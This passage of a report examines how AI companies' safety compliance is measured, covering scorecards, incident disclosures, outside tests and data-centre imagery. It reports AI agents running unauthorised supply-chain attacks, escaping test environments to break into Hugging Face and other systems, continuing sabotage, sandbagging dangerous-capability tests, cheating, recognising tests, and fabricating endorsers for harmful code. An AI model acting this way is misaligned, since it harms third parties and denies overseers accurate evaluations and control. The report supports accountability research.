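All three estimates are at least twice the number of deaths reported to the commission, so the dispute doesn't undermine the claim that most victims had gone unrecorded. Which side killed more is less certain, because it depends on how analysts handle the data where they are sparsest. The confidence intervals don't capture this uncertainty, because they only account for chance variation if the model's assumptions are correct, and the dispute is about those assumptions.

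### Police killings in the United States

Official records can also miss deaths in a rich democracy with a free press. In 2015 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published an assessment of the government's two main sources on killings by police: the bureau's own count of arrest-related deaths and the Federal Bureau of Investigation's homicide reports. Using capture-recapture, the bureau estimated that police killed an average of 928 people a year in 2003 to 2009 and 2011. Its count included about 49% of them, the FBI's reports included about 46%, and about 28% appeared in neither.

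That last figure depends on the two sources being independent. If one misses 51% of deaths and the other independently misses 54%, about 28% of deaths will be missing from both (0.51 × 0.54). But both drew heavily on information from police departments, and a department that kept a death out of one may well have kept it out of the other. Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that this dependence made the estimate too low. They used the dependence between lists of killings in other countries as a guide and estimated about 10,000 deaths over the eight years (1,250 a year), compared with 7,427 in the official assessment.

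In a 2017 article in *PLOS Medicine*, Justin Feldman and colleagues compared an official source with one that did not depend on the police. They matched 2015 death certificates with The Counted, a database that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports and information from the public. They found 487 deaths in both sources, 599 only in The Counted, and 36 only in death certificates that attributed the death to police. The same formula gives a total of (1,086 × 523) ÷ 487, or about 1,166. By this estimate, the newspaper had found 93% of the deaths, and the official system had correctly classified 45%.

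The newspaper's count of 1,086 for a single year was already higher than the official assessment's average of 928. The years and definitions differ, so this doesn't prove Lum and Ball right, but it fits their argument that estimates based on two sources that overlook the same kinds of cases will understate how many both missed.

A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2021 compared death certificates with three databases compiled outside government. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, and that the official system had failed to attribute 17,100 of those deaths, more than half, to the police. Most of these people had death certificates, but the certificates did not record that the police had killed them.

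## What existing scorecards of AI companies measure

Independent scorers rate AI companies much as coders produce the Political Terror Scale, by reading documents and turning them into scores. But the human rights coders read reports by outside monitors, whereas the AI scorers mostly read what the companies have published about themselves.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

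In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. These included having people attack their models to find flaws (*red-teaming*), sharing information about risks, and protecting their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

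Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each, producing 480 scores. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. The scorers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

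The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Forum members may have scored higher because they take more care, because they publish more, or because the commitments suit their business better.

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, so a company could fully meet the other seven and score zero on all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret.

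Both a zero and a point can be ambiguous. A zero can mean that the company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that it published too little detail. It can also mean that the scorers missed a document, since companies often take pages down or put them where they are hard to find.

| Company and indicator | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe: internal red-teaming | Adobe red-teams its image generator, but it is unclear which risks the testing covers | 0 |
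| Adobe: limiting access to model weights | No relevant evidence | 0 |
| Anthropic: detecting insider threats | Its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Meta: protecting children | It works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Palantir: detecting insider threats | It doesn't appear to develop frontier models, so it gets the point by default | 1 |

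Adobe received a zero for something it says it does. Anthropic received a point for a line in a policy, which is stronger evidence that a rule exists than that the company follows it.

The scores for model weights are especially hard to interpret. On the indicator for limiting access to staff who need it, only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned a point on the evidence. Excluding Palantir, the number of companies that limited access could be from three to 15, even if everything the companies published was true.

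A score of zero is more informative for some practices than for others. The companies averaged 34% on inviting outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying a bounty for each flaw found. A company has little reason to hide a bounty programme, because people who haven't heard of it won't send reports. If the scorers found no sign of one, the company probably didn't have one, or had opened it only to people it invited.

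Default points also affect the averages. The average for securing model weights is 17% in the study's abstract but 23% in its full table of scores, and the difference comes from three points Palantir got by default. The companies got 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%) with those three included and eight (16.7%) without them. Companies that make no audio or image models also got all four points by default for marking AI-generated content. These two defaults gave Palantir seven of its 14 points. If the scorers had left out the indicators that didn't apply, Palantir would have scored 7 out of 23, or 30%, instead of 47%.

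Two people scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to protect children, which could cover almost anything. If each scorer awarded about 53% of the points, as in the final scores, they would have agreed by chance about half the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.5.

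### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. This US non-profit publishes the index about twice a year, and the summer 2026 edition grades nine companies using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The text of the index also gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below the cut-off of 2.3.)

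The Institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each covering the areas they know best. They grade each area as a whole and choose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

The indicators rely on very different kinds of evidence, and the table sorts them by the main kind each one seems to need. The third column shows each group's share of the overall grade if every indicator within an area counted equally. These shares are only illustrative, because the experts choose their own weights.

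| Main evidence | Indicators | Share of grade | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and plans | 9 | 35% | Risk thresholds in a safety framework; a whistleblowing policy |
| The company's account of its practice | 13 | 34% | Tests for dangerous abilities; monitoring of models in internal use |
| Outside observation | 8 | 19% | Safety benchmarks that other organisations run; reported incidents |
| Public stance and participation | 7 | 12% | Signing the EU's code of practice; supporting AI laws |

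Several indicators could go in more than one group. For instance, outsiders can test whether a company marks AI-generated images, and some of the evidence on external safety testing comes from the testers. Even if four such indicators were moved to the outside observation group, it would contain only 12 of the 37.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues gave companies zeros for not disclosing this, which lowers their scores in a way the Institute's approach does not. Neither approach measures how well companies protect their weights.

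### What the survey added

The Institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. The five that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, all ranked above the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may earn credit that the other companies can't get. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators.

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return a survey. Missing answers could explain part of the drop, but reviewers also gave other reasons, including reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors. The published grades don't show how much each factor mattered.

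OpenAI disclosed that external testers finished their work only after the company had used the model widely internally. The index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. No other company disclosed how its external testing related to its internal use, so reviewers had no similar admission to criticize. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company has less reason to disclose a problem if doing so brings criticism that silence would avoid.

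A company can't report in a survey what it doesn't know. According to the Future of Life Institute, when an interviewer pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

### The graders and the publisher

The Political Terror Scale and Wang and colleagues both report how often their scorers agreed. The AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the experts thought the company mediocre or that some graded it high and others low. The experts sometimes interpreted missing evidence differently. When they graded how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The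 lack of reports may be because journalists have covered these companies less than OpenAI.

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake in the subject because it campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute discloses in the index's summary that one of the seven experts founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. These ties do not make the grades wrong. Many of the people who answer the Human Rights Measurement Initiative's surveys also work for campaigning organisations, and experts without strong opinions on AI safety may be hard to find.

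The choice of indicators is a more direct problem. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can keep it safe and under control. Whether a company has signed does not show how thoroughly it tests its models. With equal weights, full marks on this indicator would add at most 0.07 to a company's overall grade, which is small but more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+.

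According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach. Mistral releases open models that anyone can download and modify. Some indicators may suit closed models better, since a company can't stop people from removing safeguards from a model they run on their own computers. An index of risk should still count this lack of control against Mistral, but an index of compliance should do so only if Mistral had promised to keep that control. The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework or why it didn't answer the survey.

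### Scores for promises and for openness

SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses only companies' rules, by comparing their safety frameworks with a list of criteria for good risk management. In July 2025 it used 65 criteria, and a score of 0% on a criterion meant that the framework did not mention it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In a later assessment by SaferAI researchers, overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among its peers would have scored 51%.

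These scores cover only what companies promise, so a company with a demanding framework that its staff ignored would outscore one with a vague framework and careful staff. Similarly, a country whose constitution guarantees many rights can still practice torture.

Anthropic comes first in both SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index, but the two results aren't fully independent. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its section on safety frameworks, and SaferAI supplied some of the underlying evidence. If SaferAI misread a framework, both scorecards could contain the same mistake. Similarly, overlap between lists of the dead can mislead analysts when the organisations that compile the lists share sources.

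The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has published since 2023, measures what companies disclose. The latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A zero is much easier to interpret on this index, because a company that doesn't disclose how it trained a model is not being open about it, whatever the reason. But a high score does not mean that the disclosures are accurate or that the company behaves well.

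*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2024 rise looks at least partly genuine, because the eight developers included in both of the first two editions all improved, by an average of 19 points. The 2025 fall is harder to interpret, because Stanford CRFM added indicators, raised the standard for several others, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A company that published the same information in both years could have received a lower score in 2025. Fariss faced a similar problem when monitors became stricter about torture. Measuring the change in openness would require scoring the same companies against the same standard in both years.

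### What companies have to report

New laws and reporting schemes are changing the evidence available to scorers.

| Scheme | Status | What developers report | What others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including false statements. The law does not require an outside audit. |
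| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident. | A state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties. |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. | The AI Office can request documents and evaluate models under the Act. |
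| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers. | There is no routine check of the answers against practice. |

The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid false claims, but only if someone might discover them. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which could make discovery more likely. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine.

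Developers still write most of the promises themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain levels of danger. A company can't break a pledge it has withdrawn, so these changes could make full compliance easier without making anyone safer. Law and Versteeg's constitutional scores have the same weakness, because they leave out rights that a country never promised.

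European regulators will see more than the public does. Companies that follow the EU code send their full reports to the AI Office, but they can publish a shorter version, and in some cases need not publish one. An outside scorer may therefore have to give a company a zero for something the regulator knows it has done. The California law also lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish.

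The AI Safety Index describes these American and European rules to its experts as background but does not tell them to grade companies by the rules. It also counts participation in the G7 scheme as an indicator. Taking part shows some willingness to answer questions, and the standard questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers are still self-reported.

### The case for scoring disclosure

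One advantage of scoring what companies publish is fairness, because each company knows where the scorers will look and can improve its score by publishing more. The AI Safety Index also uses investigative journalism, which can uncover practices that companies have hidden. But reporters follow OpenAI much more closely than they follow Z.ai, so press evidence may penalise the company that gets more scrutiny, much as Sweden's open records generate more allegations of torture. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the companies' own documents.

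The results are also easy to check, because Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons and sources. Adobe, for example, can point to a document they missed. Scorers can also use public evidence to reject a company's own account of its compliance. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers gave it no credit because they counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for security flaws but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point either.

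The improvement in the 2024 transparency scores suggests that scoring also encourages companies to publish more, although other pressures could have contributed. In 2025, companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the rest, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes largely to those companies' effort. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

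A public record also gives later investigators claims to test. If a company states that it red-teamed a model for biological risks before release, a former employee or a regulator can contradict it, which they could not do if the company had published nothing.

A yes-or-no score may reward a company equally for publishing a transparency report and for running new tests, even though hiring someone to write the report probably costs much less than hiring a team to run the tests. Companies may therefore put their effort into the documents. They are also likely to publish good results more readily than bad ones.

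## What outsiders can observe about AI systems and their developers

Outsiders can gather some evidence about AI developers without relying on what the developers publish. They can test models, note the dates of a company's public actions, record incidents, hear from employees and photograph data centres from above. Companies can still influence this evidence, though usually less than they can influence a system card.

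### Tests of the model itself

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI designed the network to resist intruders and didn't plant a route for an attacker to find. It asked each model to take administrative control of the network's research section and gave no hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

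AISI set the task, ran it and scored it, so these results don't depend on OpenAI's account of its own models. They measure what a model can do, which matters for compliance because safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to levels of ability. An outside test can show that a model has reached a level at which its developer promised to act, but not whether the developer did so.

AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. The network was small, with no real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have achieved stronger results with a bigger budget or a human helper.

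AISI can switch off a model's safeguards because it has agreements with the developers, but a developer that disliked the results could offer less access next time. A developer can also give testers an early version of a model that differs from the one it later releases. Researchers who buy access like any other customer avoid both problems, but they can test only what the developer sells, with its safeguards on.

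Other tests look at what a model does without being asked. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which models could carry out a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on) that their instructions didn't authorise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out anything beyond a short list of targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

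### When a model recognises a test

AISI thought the main limitation of these simulations was that Astra might have detected that they were simulations and changed its behavior. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on American roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road tests were not simply too harsh. After the results came out in 2014, regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation and eventually refused to approve its next models. In September 2015 the company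 admitted that software in its cars recognised the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the emissions controls only during the test.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for instance because its training data include descriptions of them. If a model behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use, that would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated.

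A little arithmetic shows how misleading the test results could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never breaks it when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see violations in only

0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of runs.

A model that recognizes a simulation might also attack more readily than it would on the live internet, because it treats the simulation as a game with no real victims. The 29.2% figure for Astra could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real conduct.

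AISI met the same difficulty in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which placed four of Anthropic's models in 297 scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company. None started an act of sabotage. If the scenarios were a random sample of real work, zero in 297 would make a true rate above about 1% unlikely. But AISI wrote the scenarios, and all four models could reliably tell them apart from records of real use when asked. This doesn't show that the models noticed the difference without being asked, or that it affected what they did. AISI advised readers to interpret the results cautiously.

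In a second version of the test, AISI started each model partway through a sabotage attempt that another model had generated. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. This version can reveal differences that the first one misses, but it puts models in a situation that may rarely arise in practice.

A model's answers about its own conduct are also self-reports, and they are no substitute for observing what it does. In separate work on cheating, where a model completes a task by going outside the task's rules, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it and that models did not reliably report it when asked.

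Some models may also hide what they can do. Apollo Research, an outside tester whose findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding limits on its deployment. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities could therefore reflect low ability or deliberate underperformance.

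The remedy for Volkswagen was to measure cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how models behave in ordinary use, but developers hold most of the records of that use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its own tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

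### Public acts with a date

Some promises are easier to check because keeping them leaves a public record. If a company promises a system card with each major release, anyone can compare the card's publication date with the model's release date. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. It published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it released the model.

Outsiders can't tell from dates whether a card is accurate or whether staff finished the tests in time. A company can also call an early version a preview and argue that its promise applies only to the full release. OpenAI listed its later changes to the GPT-6 Astra card, but a company could edit a card without disclosing it, so outsiders need to save their own copies.

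Many commitments have a *trigger*, a condition under which the company must act. Checking these takes more work, because outsiders have to establish both that the condition occurred and that the company failed to act. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, shows how much of this outsiders can establish from public documents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The framework lists what OpenAI must then do, including adding safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

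OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but that it could not rule this out and was treating the model as High as a precaution.

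The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with such laws (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

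OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no robust test for it.

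The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that explains why High cyber ability is dangerous. But the next column, which lists the safeguards, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading is more natural, since a company may adopt a precaution that goes further than the danger that prompted it. If OpenAI meant something narrower, it could have amended the framework before the release.

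The dispute becomes clearer when broken into separate questions.

| Question | Public evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High? | The system card says so | Yes |
| Did the rule apply without long-range autonomy? | The list of safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, but OpenAI says it intended the condition | Disputed, though the text favours the critics |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI's indirect tests and internal judgement | Unknown |
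| Was internal use large-scale? | OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering internal use of its Codex tools | Probably |
| Did the safeguards meet the required standard? | OpenAI wrote that its monitoring worked after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report | Probably not |

The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This makes it harder to confidently deny that the model could complete an attack without direction, though it doesn't show that it could.

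Outsiders could state the alleged violation precisely and find most of the evidence in OpenAI's own documents, but they couldn't get a ruling. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The public evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI probably didn't follow its framework as written, but not that it knowingly broke the law.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), the Midas Project's founder argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their conduct doesn't establish what it could do. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further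 development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this but promised a technical report.

Companies influence this kind of evidence mainly through how they write their rules. If a rule is vague about when it applies, a company can choose its interpretation after learning what a stricter one would require. Scorers can limit this by judging each release against the framework in force on the release date. They can also give a separate mark to rules that are too vague to check, so that unclear drafting doesn't count as compliance.

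### Incidents in 2026

An incident can reveal a failure that tests and documents missed. In July, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents (AI models working on their own over many steps) escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its public commitments, counts more than 17,000 separate actions over one weekend.

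OpenAI's technical report and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

At least four other cases became public in the following months.

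| Case | When it happened | When the organisation responsible found it | When it became public | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Date unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's models break out of a test | Date unclear | Date unclear | Within days of OpenAI's disclosure | Meta |
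| Agents in an AISI test act against real people and organisations | 25–28 July | 28 July | By late September | AISI |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Date unclear | Date unclear | By late September | Unclear, but the Australian prime minister confirmed it |

Anthropic, Meta and AISI revealed their own cases, and the government whose system the agent entered confirmed the Medicare case. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim revealed that autonomous agents had broken in, and OpenAI later revealed that the agents were its own. The public needed both disclosures because a victim can often see what an attacker did but not who was running it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself revealed the breach, whereas Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face disclosed it first.

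The timing of the other disclosures suggests that the Hugging Face breach may have prompted them. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company didn't announce it until two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, organisations confess more readily when they think discovery is likely, and the breach may have made discovery seem more likely. It may also have led companies to search old records and find incidents they hadn't known about. The dates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so an assessor should ask when each company first knew about its incidents.

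The law did not require these disclosures. According to The Next Web, the Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting rules in California's SB 53. Three of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can therefore lose control of its agents and damage another company without having to report it under this law.

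AISI published the number of runs behind its own incident, which makes it the best documented of the five in that respect. The *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times, with live internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

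Without the number of runs, readers couldn't tell how often incidents occurred. A company that reports three incidents in a thousand tests may be doing better than one that reports two in fifty, but it may also be looking less carefully. AISI noticed its own case only because its security staff spotted unusual network traffic three days after the behaviour began. It has since begun checking past tests for similar behaviour.

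These runs took place on the live internet, but AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was still in a fictional exercise. A model may behave as if somebody were testing it even in a real setting. This makes the runs different from driving a Volkswagen on the road, which gives a valid measurement whatever the car's software detects, provided the instruments work.

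### Databases of incidents

Several projects collect reports of AI incidents so that researchers don't have to search for them one by one. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles.

Both depend heavily on the press. A dramatic failure by a famous chatbot may produce hundreds of articles, while a quiet failure in hospital or bank software may produce none. An incident involving a Chinese company may also be less likely to reach a database that relies mainly on English-language news. A rise in entries could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are covering it.

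Comparing two databases would do little to reveal the missing cases. The method that statisticians used in Peru works best when lists come from separate sources, and these databases often start from the same articles. The databases are still useful for finding cases to investigate and for checking a company's claims. A single well-documented entry can refute a company's claim that it had no serious incidents in a year, although a lack of entries doesn't show that the claim is true.

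Companies can affect incident records by settling with victims in private, describing a failure as routine maintenance, or announcing it when other news will attract more attention. Fixed criteria for what to record make it harder to mislabel a failure. For example, a database that records every unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems is less open to dispute than one that records "safety incidents".

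### What employees can reveal

Employees can know things that outsiders can't observe, such as whether a team skipped a test or an executive overruled its advice. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date, according to people familiar with the process. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outsiders could already see that the system card was late, but they had to rely on insiders to learn how the company had done the testing.

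Staff can also reveal incidents. In the same month, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. Executives told employees about the breach that April but decided not to tell the public, partly because the hacker had taken no customer information. The breach became public more than a year later through people who knew about it.

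An employee who discloses a developer's conduct may see only part of a decision, misunderstand it or hold a grudge. Anonymity protects sources but makes it harder for readers to judge their credibility. Disclosures are also more likely from a large company in San Francisco, with many former employees and reporters nearby, than from a small developer in a country where speaking to journalists is dangerous. An assessor should therefore look for documents or a second witness, and shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of good conduct.

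Companies can strongly discourage disclosure. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements and released former employees from them. A company can also limit how many people know about a decision, which makes it easier to identify anyone who discloses it.

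SB 53 protects employees of large developers whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law itself. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections don't cover reports to newspapers. Other employees may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

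The EU's AI Office also has an anonymous channel for reports about developers. A regulator who receives a tip can demand documents, which a journalist can't do. But the public may learn nothing about the tip for months, so protected disclosures could improve enforcement without giving an outside scorer new evidence.

Breaking a voluntary promise may be legal, in which case an employee who reports it has little protection. If the law requires a company to follow its framework, breaking the same promise is a violation that some employees can safely report. A precise framework then has another advantage over a vague one, because employees can more easily tell when the company has broken it.

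### Data centres from above

Developers train their largest models in data centres that are too big to hide. Satellite images show when construction starts, how many buildings stand on a site and how much cooling equipment each one has. The cooling equipment helps indicate how much power a site can use, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The research group Epoch AI combines such images with permits and company announcements to estimate how much power a site can supply to its chips.

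Outsiders can also observe power equipment to find gaps between what a company has permission to do and what it does. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, arranged flights over the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The city's mayor had said that only 15 were running, but thermal images showed at least 33 giving off heat. The images didn't settle whether this was legal, because local officials held that temporary turbines didn't need a permit in their first year.

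Researchers can turn a power estimate into a rough estimate of computing capacity. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and 80 of them reach the computers. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the site can run about 57,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ a second. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the site would need

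10²⁶ ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.3 million seconds,

or about 50 days, to reach that threshold.

Each step in estimating a company's computing capacity from photographs of its data centers adds uncertainty. Newer chips do far more computation with the same power, and an owner may not fill a building with chips until months after finishing it. The result is an estimate only of what the company could do, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and a photograph looks the same in each case.

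Detailed power records might help distinguish these uses. Chips training one large model tend to work in step, whereas demand from customers rises and falls with the time of day. But the utility and the company hold those records, and a site that runs several jobs at once would make the pattern harder to detect. A company can also make its power use harder to interpret by renting computers from a cloud provider, spreading its training over several sites or generating its own electricity.

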